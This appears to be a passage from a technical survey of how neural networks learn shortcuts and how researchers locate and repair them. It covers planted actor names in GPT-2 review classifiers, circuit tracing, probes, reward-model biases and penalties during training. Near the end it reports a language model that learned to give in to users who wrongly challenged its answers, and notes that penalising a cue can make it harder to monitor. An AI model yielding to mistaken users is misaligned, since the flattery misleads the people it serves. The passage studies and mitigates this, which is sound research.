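| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |

Muting works very well on ResNet-50 when labels are scarce, but a new head performs nearly as well with 200 labels per group. On AlexNet, a new head does better than muting in three of the four comparisons. So how well muting works depends on the network, perhaps because some embeddings are easier to separate into features than others.

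ResNet-50's accuracy on Waterbirds rose sharply as Ahsan and colleagues muted the first units, then stayed level until they had muted over 70% of the units. They take this as evidence of a stable separation between shortcut and core features, but it may also mean that most units hardly affect the model's predictions. They don't report muting the same number of random units, which would have been a useful control.

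### Features that change with the data

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that sparse autoencoders are not yet reliable enough for repairing models. The features an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. In one case they cite, an autoencoder trained on chat-formatted text had a feature for refusing requests that did not carry over to web text. Changing a feature can also have different effects on similar inputs, and several different features may seem to control the same behaviour. These problems matter for shortcuts because a repair has to work on data where the usual correlation has changed.

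Their evidence comes mostly from language models, and they don't dismiss the method entirely. They mention an autoencoder trained on code, whose features for regular expressions helped a model with tasks that needed them, and some evidence that autoencoders for different models find similar concepts. The ResNet-50 results also support the method, because muting the autoencoders' units helped on balanced test pictures even though the autoencoders had learned from skewed data. Results were similar across three training runs. But these tests changed only how often each combination appeared, and similar accuracy doesn't show that each run found the same features.

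### One unit for two features

Le and colleagues had already found neurons that responded to both the lesion and the patch. Ahsan and colleagues use an autoencoder to separate such mixtures, but the sparsity penalty can create new mixtures when two features usually appear together.

In an invented example, the first coordinate of an embedding is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for water and 0 for land. A waterbird on water is (1, 1). With one unit per coordinate, each unit would have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of 2. A single joint unit that points along (0.71, 0.71) can represent the same picture with an activation of 1.41. If each unit's direction has length 1, as is usual, the penalty is lower with the joint unit. The autoencoder can keep separate units for exceptions, such as a waterbird on land.

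On a balanced set of labelled pictures, the joint unit is active only for waterbirds on water. Its correlation is 0.58 with both the water and the waterbird, so it is as much a bird unit as a background unit. Muting it changes the embedding of a waterbird on water to (0, 0), the embedding of a landbird on land. If it isn't muted, the background stays in the embedding.

Labelling pictures from only one class would hide the problem, although Ahsan and colleagues present this option as an advantage of their method. Among waterbirds, the joint unit is active exactly when there is water, so its correlation with water is 1 and it looks like a pure background unit. In their ResNet-50 experiments, labels from one class worked almost as well as labels from both, so joint units may be rare there or do little harm.

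Lee and colleagues make the same point with a translation model that chooses masculine words. If every doctor in the data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that is active for male doctors could represent either profession or gender. The model is biased if it chooses masculine words because of the profession, but if the neuron represents gender, the model may just be expressing the person's gender. Telling these apart requires examples of women who are doctors or men who aren't.

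A joint unit makes a shortcut hard to locate, because its apparent location depends partly on the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained on balanced pictures would benefit less from a joint unit and might form separate ones. The background would then appear to be in a different unit, even though the network under study hadn't changed.

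## Actor names in a film-review classifier

A researcher can replace an actor's name in a film review without changing any other word, whereas it is harder to change part of a picture without disturbing the rest. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2025) uses actors' names to trace a shortcut through GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads.

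The training data came from IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, with each review cut to two sentences. In a small share of the training reviews, an actor's name was replaced with that of a "Good" actor if the review was positive or a "Bad" actor if it was negative. A separate network was trained for each of four arbitrarily chosen pairs of actors, including Morgan Freeman with Adam Sandler and Tom Hanks with Nicolas Cage. Each network learned from 24,862 reviews to answer "A" for negative and "B" for positive. Each of the roughly 10,000 test reviews appears in three versions, with the original actor, the Good actor and the Bad actor.

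The table shows average accuracy when each planted actor appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, which is 72 reviews.

| Test reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

When the actor's name is associated with the opposite sentiment from the review's, accuracy falls by 29.8 points on positive reviews and 36.5 on negative ones. Eshuijs and colleagues use the average, 33.1 points, to measure how much the shortcut reduces accuracy.

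At a frequency of 1%, the networks correctly classified only 1% to 7% of negative reviews with a Good actor. At 0.1%, or 24 reviews, accuracy on these negative reviews fell by about 15 points for two of the actor pairs and by less than one point for the other two. Accuracy still fell by an average of 4 points at this lower frequency when only 80% of an actor's planted reviews had the expected label.

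### Scoring each part of the network

GPT-2 normally gives a score to every word piece in its vocabulary, but this classifier uses only the scores for "A" and "B" at the last position of the text. As in CLIP, the final state is a sum of what each attention head and each MLP layer adds. Leaving normalisation aside, one can therefore calculate how much any part pushes the answer towards one label:

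LD(z) = z · (u_A − u_B)

Here z is the part's output, and u_A and u_B are the weight vectors for the two labels. A positive value favours "A", the label for a negative review.

In an invented example, the network reads a positive review that mentions Nicolas Cage.

| Part of the network | Score for A | Score for B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late head, reading "Cage" | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Late head, reading a random name | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
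| Everything else | 1.0 | 2.2 | −1.2 |

With the name Cage, the negative score exceeds the positive score by 0.8, so the network wrongly classifies the review as negative. Replacing the head's output with its output from the run with the random name changes this difference to −1.1, and the network correctly classifies the review as positive. The change of 1.9 is the head's share of the name's effect. A head that raised both scores by 5 would have a large output but add nothing to the difference, so it wouldn't affect which label the network chooses.

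### From the name to the label

Eshuijs and colleagues used path patching, a version of activation patching in which the researcher also chooses which later parts of the network receive the swapped state. They took the replacement states from a run on the same review, with the actor's name changed to a random name of the same gender. Both names had the same number of word pieces, so the positions in the two runs lined up.

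They applied it to 200 positive reviews with a Bad actor. First they sent each part's swapped state directly to the output. Head 11.2 (layer 11, head 2, counting layers from 0) changed the difference most, followed by heads 10.10 and 10.6. They call these three the label heads. No MLP layer had much direct effect. Head 11.2 paid more attention to the planted name than to random names, and its output favoured one label more strongly.

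Next they swapped the states of earlier parts, but let the change reach the output only through the label heads. This time the MLP layers mattered, and the first one mattered most. They interpret this to mean that MLP layers look up features of the actor at the name's own position, and that the label heads later copy these features to the last position, where they push the output towards a label.

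The architecture partly explains this result. The classifier computes its answer from the last position, and only attention moves information between positions, so at least one attention head had to carry information about the actor's name there. But the architecture didn't require so few heads to account for most of the effect, or require those heads to be in the last layers.

Later words in a review can outweigh the influence of an actor's name, so "decisions" is too strong a word in Eshuijs and colleagues' claim that the label heads make "premature decisions that bypass contextual analysis". What a head copies from the name's position is indeed settled before the rest of the review, because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and the state there can't contain anything from later words. But how much attention the name gets also depends on the last position, which has access to the whole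 text. Other parts of the network add evidence too, and 54.3% of positive reviews with a Bad actor were still classified correctly.

The top heads also vary by actor. Head 11.2 is among the top three for the Bad actor in three of the four pairs. The exception is Adam Sandler, whose top heads are 10.10, 10.0 and 11.6. For Morgan Freeman, the other actor in that pair, the top heads at the same frequency are 11.1, 10.6 and 11.2, so paired actors can have no top heads in common. The general pattern of early MLP layers and late heads held in all these tests.

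### How much the circuit reproduces

A circuit is a set of parts that together produce a behaviour. To test their circuit, Eshuijs and colleagues gave the network reviews with a random name and patched in states from a run with the Bad actor's name, but only along the path from the first MLP layer to the label heads and from there to the output. If this path carried the whole shortcut, accuracy would change as much as it does when the review itself contains the Bad actor's name.

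| Reviews | Random name | Bad actor | Random name, circuit patched in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

The circuit reproduced 57% of the fall in accuracy on positive reviews and 69% of the rise on negative ones. This is good evidence that the circuit carries much of the shortcut's effect, since the name never appeared in the patched reviews. The rest of the effect must come through other parts of the model, such as the later MLP layers that the circuit leaves out. Eshuijs and colleagues don't report the same test with a randomly chosen circuit of equal size.

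These are shares of a change in accuracy, which can differ from shares of the push. In the invented example, 60% of the head's push of 1.9 is 1.14, just enough to move the total from −1.1 to 0.04 and flip the answer. On a review with stronger evidence in the other direction, the same 60% would not flip the answer.

### Detecting the name and switching off the heads

The trace led to a detection method called Head-based Token Attribution (HTA). It selects the heads whose outputs favour one label strongly and gives each word piece i the score

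HTA(i) = Σ Aᵢ · LD(xᵢ W)

where the sum runs over the selected heads. Aᵢ is the attention that the last position pays to position i, xᵢ is the state there, and W is the head's weight matrix. The late head's 2.0 in the invented example could come from an attention of 0.4 on "Cage" and a difference of 5 at that position.

Eshuijs and colleagues tested whether HTA gives higher scores to a Bad actor's name than to random names in the same 1,000 positive reviews. They compared HTA with LIME, which deletes words and records how the prediction changes, and with integrated gradients, which adds up gradients as the input goes from blank to complete. HTA and LIME separated the two kinds of name about equally well, and both beat integrated gradients. HTA left a wider gap between the scores, which makes it easier to choose a cut-off. It also needs one run of the network per review, compared with thousands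 for LIME.

The test is easier than a real search because the researchers already knew which word to check. However, on reviews without planted names, HTA gave its highest score to the "10" in "Rating: 4/10", a natural shortcut that earlier research had found in IMDB. The researchers warn that a high score can mislead when a token such as a full stop carries information from the whole sentence before it.

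They also switched off the high-scoring heads in one network. Its figures match those for the pair Tom Hanks and Nicolas Cage.

| Reviews | Good actor | Original actor | Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97.7% → 89.4% | 82.5% → 82.2% | 62.9% → 81.4% |
| Negative | 31.6% → 61.8% | 72.5% → 73.1% | 88.7% → 74.8% |

The average accuracy loss fell from 30 points to 6, and accuracy with the original actors hardly changed. The Bad actor now lowers accuracy on positive reviews by less than one point, but the Good actor still lowers accuracy on negative reviews by 11. Perhaps heads that remained switched on carry part of the Good actor's effect.

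For the Bad actor, switching off the heads removed nearly all of the effect on positive reviews, although the patched circuit had reproduced only 57% of it. The two results are compatible because the circuit test passes on only what the first MLP layer sends to the heads, while switching off the heads also blocks what the later MLP layers send through them.

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted Freeman and Sandler in 5% of the reviews and trained only a linear classification head on frozen embeddings from DistilBERT, another language model. The contradicting actor caused an average drop of 18.6 points. They then used invariant risk minimization, a training method that takes several sets of data in which the cue's reliability differs and penalises a classifier that isn't optimal for all of them. With a strong penalty, the average drop shrank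 to 4.9 points, but negative reviews still lost 14.8 points with Freeman in them, while positive reviews gained 5.1 with Sandler. The network still responded to both names, but the average understated this because the two changes had opposite signs and partly cancelled out.

The shortcut is also in a different part of the model in this experiment. The encoder was frozen, so its attention heads could not adapt to the planted names. The new linear head must therefore have learned to use information that DistilBERT's embeddings already contained.

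### Entanglement between two probes

Tracing a circuit takes many patched runs per network. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, a paper from a student workshop at the language-technology conference ACL, proposes a cheaper warning sign. It fits one linear probe for the task label and another for the shortcut at each layer, then takes the absolute cosine between their weight vectors:

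E = |cos(w_task, w_shortcut)|

Singh calls this entanglement and expects a shortcut to do harm when it is high in the deeper layers.

The experiments use three cues and two language models with about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Two of the cues are planted in short film-review sentences. One puts negative sentences in capital letters and positive ones in lower case. The other adds the prefix "Speaker 1:" to positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" to negative ones. The third cue, word overlap, occurs naturally in MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. Pairs that share many words are more likely to be labeled "entailment".

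Singh trained with each cue at 99% strength, then again with a penalty on entanglement. The gap is accuracy on test data that follow the cue minus accuracy on data where the cue is absent or uninformative.

| Cue and model | Gap before penalty | Accuracy without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals, Llama | 30.2 | 69.6% → 79.6% |
| Capitals, Gemma | 37.4 | 61.2% → 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix, Llama | 14.0 | 86.0% → 85.8% |
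| Speaker prefix, Gemma | 11.5 | 88.2% → 88.0% |
| Shared words, Llama | 15.0 | 80.2% → 90.2% |
| Shared words, Gemma | 13.0 | 81.3% → 91.3% |

Entanglement was clearly highest for capitals, which also did the most damage. The probes could decode the speaker prefix almost perfectly, but its entanglement was low and the penalty didn't help. Singh concludes that entanglement, unlike decodability, shows when a shortcut is harmful and when a repair is worth trying.

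The shared words don't fit this conclusion. In Singh's plots, their entanglement in Llama is roughly 0.10 to 0.15, about the same as the speaker prefix's, and in Gemma it is no higher than the prefix's. Yet the penalty appeared to help with shared words but not with the prefix. The prefix's gap was nearly as large as the shared words' gap, so the prefix wasn't harmless either.

Like the cosine in the ultrasound study, entanglement can miss a cue that affects the predictions or flag one that doesn't. It is also a less direct measure of the model's behaviour than the cosine, because it compares two probes, neither of which produces the predictions. For the film-review sentences, Singh fitted the probes on only 100 examples, which is too few to determine the probes' directions well when each embedding has more than a thousand numbers.

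The repair results need replication before anyone relies on them. All four improvements are exactly 10.0 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence across two models and two tasks. The additional curves in one figure are runs with other random seeds according to its caption, but "illustrative seed-variation envelopes" according to its title.

### Which of two features a classifier learns

A larger set of experiments from 2026 measures feature strength, which predicts the feature a classifier will learn when two features fit the training labels equally well. For example, the experimenters trained Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested it on Spanish prose and English code. If it groups Spanish prose with Spanish code, it has learned to classify by language.

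They took 37 features, including hedging, capital letters, medical topics and lying, and combined them into 663 pairs. Each pair had two contests, one for each way of matching the features. The result D is the average log-odds, over the two kinds of test passage, that the classifier follows feature A and not feature B. One number s per feature predicts it fairly well:

D ≈ s_A − s_B

If two features have strengths of 9 and 6, the classifier should follow the stronger one with log-odds of 3, or about 20 to 1. When the experimenters left out a pair and used the other pairs to predict which feature would win, they were right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned models and 96.5% for linear probes. Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters) were among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest.

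The strengths for fine-tuning and for probes had a rank correlation of only 0.63. A probe on embeddings averaged over the passage mostly followed whichever feature shifted that average more. Averaging dilutes a single word but preserves a cue present in every word. Fine-tuned models were far more sensitive than probes to cues such as a single planted word. The experimenters suspect that fine-tuning uses attention to find such cues, as the label heads do with an actor's name.

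Entanglement describes an already trained network and feature strength predicts what a network will learn, but neither locates the shortcut. The predictions apply when the two features always occur together in training, which is less common in practice than a strong but imperfect correlation. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of the fine-tuned models gave the same answer to every input and used neither feature. Language models wrote most of the passages, and AI agents ran most of the experiments without a detailed review of the code. The experimenters think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong.

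### From a name to tone, length or format

Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether networks process other shortcuts in the same way as names. Their trace depended on swapping a name for another of the same length at the same position. This method is hard to apply to shortcuts such as review length or tone, because reviews of different lengths lack matching positions, and making a review more cheerful changes words throughout, including some that are legitimate evidence of the reviewer's opinion.

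Researchers can still test for a cue by editing the whole text. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), one language model proposes cues written as small yes-or-no programs, and another rewrites examples until the program returns no, while keeping their meaning the same. If the classifier's confidence in the label associated with the cue falls, it relied on the cue. This test confirmed nine of ten suspected cues in one MNLI classifier and six in another, but none in the sentiment classifiers. It can be used on a cue spread across the text if a program can recognise that cue, which is easier for length than for tone. It does not show where the cue is located inside the network.

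A cue spread over the text can still have a simple form by the time it reaches the output. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. They subtracted the average final-layer state of concise correct answers from that of wordy ones and removed the resulting direction from the model's states. In an older reward model that favoured long answers, the correlation between length and score on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. The same approach reduced biases related to the order of answers and expressions of doubt. It failed for agreement with the user, because removing the preference for agreeing with mistaken users also removed useful agreement or something else of value.

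Formatting may be detectable in a model's early layers. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *SteerRM* that the sparse-autoencoder features most sensitive to Markdown, a notation for headings and bold text, were mostly in layers 1 to 3 of several reward models. But they searched only the first ten layers, because their autoencoders reconstructed later layers badly. Markdown also consists of particular symbols, so it may resemble a series of actor names more than a tone.

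Calling an attention head a "length head" or a "tone head" would require particular care. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) tested whether a score from ten heads linked to unfair answers actually measured the answers' length. Across all the prompts, the score's correlation with length was −0.76. Within one set of short answers to the same kind of prompt, its correlation was −0.03 with length and 0.69 with unfairness. The overall correlation with length came from differences between the prompts, which changed the wording as well as the length.

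The circuit for actor names is therefore weak evidence about diffuse cues such as tone. In a classifier like GPT-2, information about tone would also have to reach the last position through attention, but many heads might each carry a little of it from many words. Capitalization would be a good first test because it doesn't change what the words mean. Uppercase words often split into more tokens, so a researcher would have to match whole words instead of token positions, or switch off heads one at a time and count how many it takes to remove the effect.

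## How the seven cases compare, and what they can say about a model's failure

| Case | Did the researchers know the cue in advance? | Part of the model examined | What they changed | Did they test reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted patches | Yes, they planted it | Gradients; first-layer weights | Patches in training and test images | Yes |
| Scanner type in fetal ultrasound | Yes, from metadata | Final-layer weights | Mix of scanners in the training data | No |
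| Firefighters and fire trucks | No | Classification head on CLIP | Generated test images; a penalty in training | For three phrases |
| Bird backgrounds through the layers | Yes, with a mask for each picture | States at each layer | The background's states | Yes |
| Networks trained with and without the shortcut | Yes | Blocks of layers | Each block's training data | Yes |
| Background cues in CLIP | Yes, but not which heads carried it | Attention heads; sparse features | Heads' contributions; feature weights | Yes |
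| Actor names in film reviews | Yes, they planted it | Attention heads and MLP layers | Names, internal states and heads | Yes |

Only the firefighter case began without a named cue. In the other six, someone had planted the cue or already suspected it. The cases therefore show more about how well these methods confirm a suspected cause than about how well they find an unsuspected one.

### What each kind of evidence supports

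Decodability is the weakest evidence about a failure, because a model may not use the information that a probe can decode, as with head A in the invented bird example.

Weight alignment is somewhat stronger evidence because it involves the weights that produce the score. It supports the claim that the head gives higher scores along a direction resembling the cue, but it does not show whether the cue moves the embedding along that direction. The scanner cosine could therefore produce both false alarms and misses, though alignment is good enough for listing suspected shortcuts.

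Intervening on a trained model supports the claim that this network's answers to the tested inputs depend on the cue. The most direct intervention is to edit the input, as with the actors' names, provided that nothing else changes with the cue. Editing an internal state also gives some idea of which parts of the network carry the effect, but it can create a state that no input would produce. Neither edit shows how the network came to rely on the cue.

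Retraining on changed data gives the best evidence of where a model's reliance on a cue came from. If a network relies on the cue only when the training data contains the correlation, and nothing else differs, the correlation caused the reliance. But the retrained network is a different network and may have learned some other cue, so intervening on the deployed model gives better evidence of why it misread a particular scan. The experiment with patched ships provided both kinds of evidence.

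### One cue, several locations

Several of the cases involve bird backgrounds, but their results differ on where the background is encoded. In a ResNet-50, replacing the background's own states had little effect beyond about three fifths of the network's depth. In a ResNet-18, the fifth of six blocks had the largest share of the encoding, while the head had the largest share of the forgetting. In CLIP, the attention heads with most of the direct effect were in the last four layers.

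The networks differ, but a single network could produce all these answers, because each method measures something different. Probing shows which layers the cue can be read from. Patching shows the layers at which the cue's original positions still control the answer. Training blocks on clean or skewed data shows which layers' training data matters. Adding up the attention heads' contributions identifies the parts that write directly into the final embedding, but misses the earlier parts that feed into them. For example, a cue can enter at the first layer, spread to other positions by the seventh, and do harm only through the weights of the classification head.

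Agreement between two methods wouldn't prove that either is right. *LACUNA* (2026), which presents a testbed for methods that make language models forget information, explains that checking one way of locating knowledge against another is circular, because nobody knows independently where a model stores that knowledge. The testbed avoids this by choosing which parameters will hold the information before the model is trained on it. Among the seven cases, the MNIST one came closest to such a test, because only the pattern planted in the corner of the images could affect the weights for that corner.

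### A drop in accuracy at a new hospital

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90% of patients at the hospital where its developers trained it, but only 70% at a new one. The developers suspect it relies on a scanner cue, so they find a scanner direction in the embedding and give every image the same value along it. Accuracy at the new hospital rises to 78%. With this intervention, the scanner cue accounts for 8 of the 20 percentage points lost.

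Another edit might recover 5 points or 11, because an edit can leave part of the cue behind or remove some of the anatomy with it. The 8 points are also a net figure, so the edit may have corrected the answers for ten patients in every hundred and made them wrong for two.

The other 12 points could come from cues that nobody has listed, such as text in the corner of the image or a type of bed that appears in the scans of the sickest patients. They could also come from poorer images at the new hospital, which the developers can test for by adding the same amount of noise to images from the old one. Or the core features may have shifted, for example because patients at the new hospital come in at an earlier stage of the disease, when its signs are fainter. The developers can test for this by comparing patients at the same stage. Any points that remain after these tests are unexplained, which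 is not evidence of a hidden shortcut.

Part of the 12 points may also come from losing the help that the scanner cue gave at the old hospital. Suppose neutralising the cue there lowers accuracy from 90% to 86%. The 20-point drop then consists of 4 points of lost help, 8 points of harm that the cue does at the new hospital, and 8 points that remain when the cue is neutralised at both. Testing only at the new hospital would miss the 4 points of lost help.

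The shares of different causes don't need to add up to 100% either. Suppose the only two causes are the scanner cue and blurred images. Some mistakes may need both, because blur weakens the evidence from the anatomy and lets the scanner cue change the answer. Fixing either cause corrects these mistakes. For other patients, either cause alone is enough to produce the mistake, so the developers have to fix both. The table shows two ways in which 20 extra mistakes per hundred patients could arise.

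| | Situation 1 | Situation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes due to the scanner cue alone | 2 | 8 |
| Mistakes due to blur alone | 12 | 2 |
| Mistakes that need both causes | 6 | 0 |
| Mistakes for which either cause is enough | 0 | 10 |
| Corrected by neutralising the cue | 8 | 8 |
| Corrected by sharpening the images | 18 | 2 |
| Corrected by doing both | 20 | 20 |

Neutralising the cue recovers 8 points in both situations. The separate gains from the two repairs add up to 26 points in the first situation and 10 in the second. A developer who subtracted 8 from 20 and blamed blur for the remaining 12 would therefore misjudge what sharpening alone could achieve. Averaging each cause's gain over the two possible orders of repair gives shares that add up to 20. The cue's share is 5 points in the first situation and 13 in the second, although neutralising it alone would still gain 8 in both. Measuring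 the repairs separately and together is more informative than any single set of shares.

### Several shortcuts, or unknown ones

A network may also use different shortcuts for different pictures, and a map averaged over the whole dataset can hide them. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* therefore takes the earlier method of comparing three models' region rankings and applies it to each picture separately. If u, v and w are the rankings for the audited model, the attribute model and the model trained on balanced data, the picture's shortcut score is

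corr(u − û, v − v̂)

where û and v̂ are the parts of u and v that a linear regression on w predicts. The score is high when the audited model and the attribute model rank regions similarly in ways that the balanced model doesn't explain. Each region's contribution to the correlation gives a shortcut map. Swapping the roles of the balanced model and the attribute model gives a task map. The method then describes all the pictures' maps as mixes of eight recurring patterns, called shortcut groups.

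On CelebA, nine of the ten pictures most typical of one group showed men and eight showed blond people. The audited transformer misclassified nine of the ten. The researchers estimated each group's error rate on half of the test pictures and used these rates to rank the other half. On all five datasets, the top fifth of the ranking contained clearly more than a fifth of the errors, so the groups can help an auditor choose which pictures to inspect.

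The evidence that the maps show what a model relies on is weaker. The researchers masked the regions that the group maps marked as shortcuts and measured the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, defined by class and attribute. The gap narrowed in only three of the ten combinations of dataset and network, and in one of those three, random masks narrowed it about as much. A region can also count towards the shortcut score because both models give it less importance than expected, so the model may not use every marked region.

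Editing the network's internal states worked better. Suppressing shortcut regions while amplifying task regions narrowed the gap by 0.1 to 12.8 points in all ten combinations. But much of the improvement may have come from the amplification, as it did with the bird heads in CLIP. The main control shuffled the regions only for suppression.

The method needs labels for the suspected attribute, despite the word "discovery" in the paper's title, and it handles one attribute at a time. The researchers suggest first using other methods to find subsets of pictures with many errors, then testing the attributes those subsets point to. This may still miss combinations of attributes. When two cues agree, neutralising one may change nothing because the model can still use the other, so developers should test them together as well as separately.

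### Does the location tell a developer where to repair?

A developer might expect a repair to work best where the cue is stored. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this expectation with 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 28 layers. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence, such as the Space Needle, so that the model no longer completed the sentence with "Seattle". Then they restored the original states in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the answer's lost probability returned. Separately, they edited the weights of one layer at a time to make the model give a false answer, and compared how well this worked across nine layers.

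Edits did not work better at the layers with stronger tracing effects. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing had little left to explain here, because the edits had an average success score above 96% at every layer except the last. But in tests with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

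Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override information from another. Tracing can therefore find where the information is without identifying where a change would be effective.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, agree that edits guided by such tracing often do no better than updating the whole model. But they got more durable results by editing the layers that look up a fact, before later parts of the model turn it into an answer. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they identified these layers by finding where a probe's accuracy rose quickly. Editing them made the old answers harder to recover with multiple-choice questions or by retraining on half of the edited facts. The location of an edit may therefore matter more for making a change last than for changing one answer,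 which is relevant to shortcuts because a repair has to work in new conditions.

Inferring a behaviour's location from a successful edit is also risky. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, edited 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in a language model to make its answers more truthful. When they optimised the edits, editing 16 random heads often worked as well as editing the 16 that probes had picked out. They also tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model. An optimised edit can add new behaviour in a part of the model that had nothing to do with the old behaviour, so this objection is weaker when a researcher only removes a head's contribution.

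Results since then have varied by model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared tracing with editing success across the layers of two models. The rank correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other, although different ways of locating facts agreed closely in both. In image classifiers, *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found that repairs at different layers gave very different results and that no fixed choice of layer is guaranteed to be best. That paper and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026), on language models, use gradients to choose the layer to edit.

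Even in the right layer, a repair can damage whatever is mixed with the cue. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and the three unlearning algorithms the same. With all three, models with less entangled representations better balanced forgetting what they should with retaining the rest. Removing a shortcut would probably also damage a core feature that shares its units, as in the joint bird-and-water unit from the sparse autoencoder example.

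### Penalising reliance during training

Developers can also penalise reliance itself. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, call this reliance shaping. In its simplest form, the training loss is

task loss + λ · average of (g · v)²

where v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the cue, g is the gradient of the class score with respect to the embedding, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear head, g is just the weight vector. In the invented bird example, v is (0, 1), so the penalty before multiplying by λ is 0 for head A and 4 for head B. If every training picture follows the shortcut, the task loss can't distinguish A from B, but the penalty can.

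Fel and colleagues tested this on a version of Waterbirds in which all 2,066 training birds had the matching background. To find v, they placed 64 birds on both backgrounds and averaged the change in the embedding. The network was DINOv2, an image transformer pretrained without labels. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with standard training and between 93% and 97.7% with reliance shaping, depending on the form of the penalty. Reliance shaping did far better than BEE's penalty, which reached 57.9%, but the networks differ, and BEE lacked the information about the background that the 64 pairs supplied.

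The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of layer. With a frozen encoder, using the average change in the embedding as the direction gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while using the weights of a logistic probe gave about 80%. As in the invented scanner example, the probe's weights were a worse guide to the cue's effect than the average change. Applying the penalty at the ninth block instead of the last layer still gave a worst-group accuracy between 85.9% and 93.8%.

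Training against a direction can also make the cue harder to monitor. The cue may move to another direction, disappear from the layer, or survive in a form that only a nonlinear probe can read. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed v every 100 steps and tested both the original direction and newly fitted probes. At the last layer, the original direction still detected the background almost perfectly under some penalties. Under the penalties that gave the most accurate models, its detection fell to near chance, and a new nonlinear probe also failed. At the ninth block, the original direction kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 with every penalty. A developer who wants to keep checking for the cue may therefore prefer a slightly less accurate repair.

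The same approach worked on a language model that had become more likely to give in to users who wrongly challenged its answers. The original direction's AUROC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, while a newly fitted linear probe still detected this behaviour perfectly. Another language model had judged that less than 1% of the training examples showed the behaviour, and removing 30,000 suspicious pairs of answers helped only slightly. A developer may therefore be able to find a behaviour inside a model but not trace it to particular training examples.

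Fel and colleagues also used a language model to look for shortcuts in chest X-rays. In the 1,152 training images, a chest drain, a treatment for a collapsed lung, perfectly predicted the diagnosis. The language model rated 120 features from a sparse autoencoder by how likely they were to mark something other than the disease. It picked out drains, along with ECG leads, text and image borders. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with standard training and 56.0% with training on balanced data. Several of the penalties based on these features matched or exceeded 56.0%.

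The search depended partly on human labels. The language model had no drain labels, but the researchers gave it 600 images balanced by drain status and chose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on images labelled for drains. Each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.
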